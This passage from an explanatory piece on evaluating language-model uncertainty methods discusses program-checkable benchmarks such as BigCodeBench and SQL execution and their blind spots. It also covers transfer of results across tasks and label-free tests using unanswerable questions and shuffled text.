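The other remedy is to use tasks whose answers a program can check. Besides COLLIE, Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of Python problems that come with tests for the finished code. These marks don't depend on wording, length or a judge's opinion. The IBM researchers' check for SQL, which runs the database query, works similarly.

Such checks can still accept a wrong answer. If a database has no bridge that opened in 1932, the conditions `year > 1932` and `year >= 1932` return the same rows, so a query with the wrong condition passes. Code can also pass every supplied test and fail on a case the tests leave out.

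A larger limitation is that results on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary questions. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that no method did best on every task. Eigenscore and the probability of the greedy answer did well on code, which has longer outputs, while other methods did better on other tasks. A researcher can't learn from Python programs how well Jaccard or cosine detects false statements about history, even if the programs are marked accurately.

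Ielanskyi and colleagues also used two tests that don't require marking answers as correct or incorrect. In one, they checked whether an uncertainty estimate was higher for questions with no answer in the supplied text or no settled answer. In the other, they shuffled more and more of the words in a story and checked whether uncertainty about questions on it rose. These tests measure whether a method detects unusual or damaged input, but a model can also be wrong about a clear question. The shuffling test gave different rankings from the others, and the length of the generated answer did very well on it as an uncertainty estimate.
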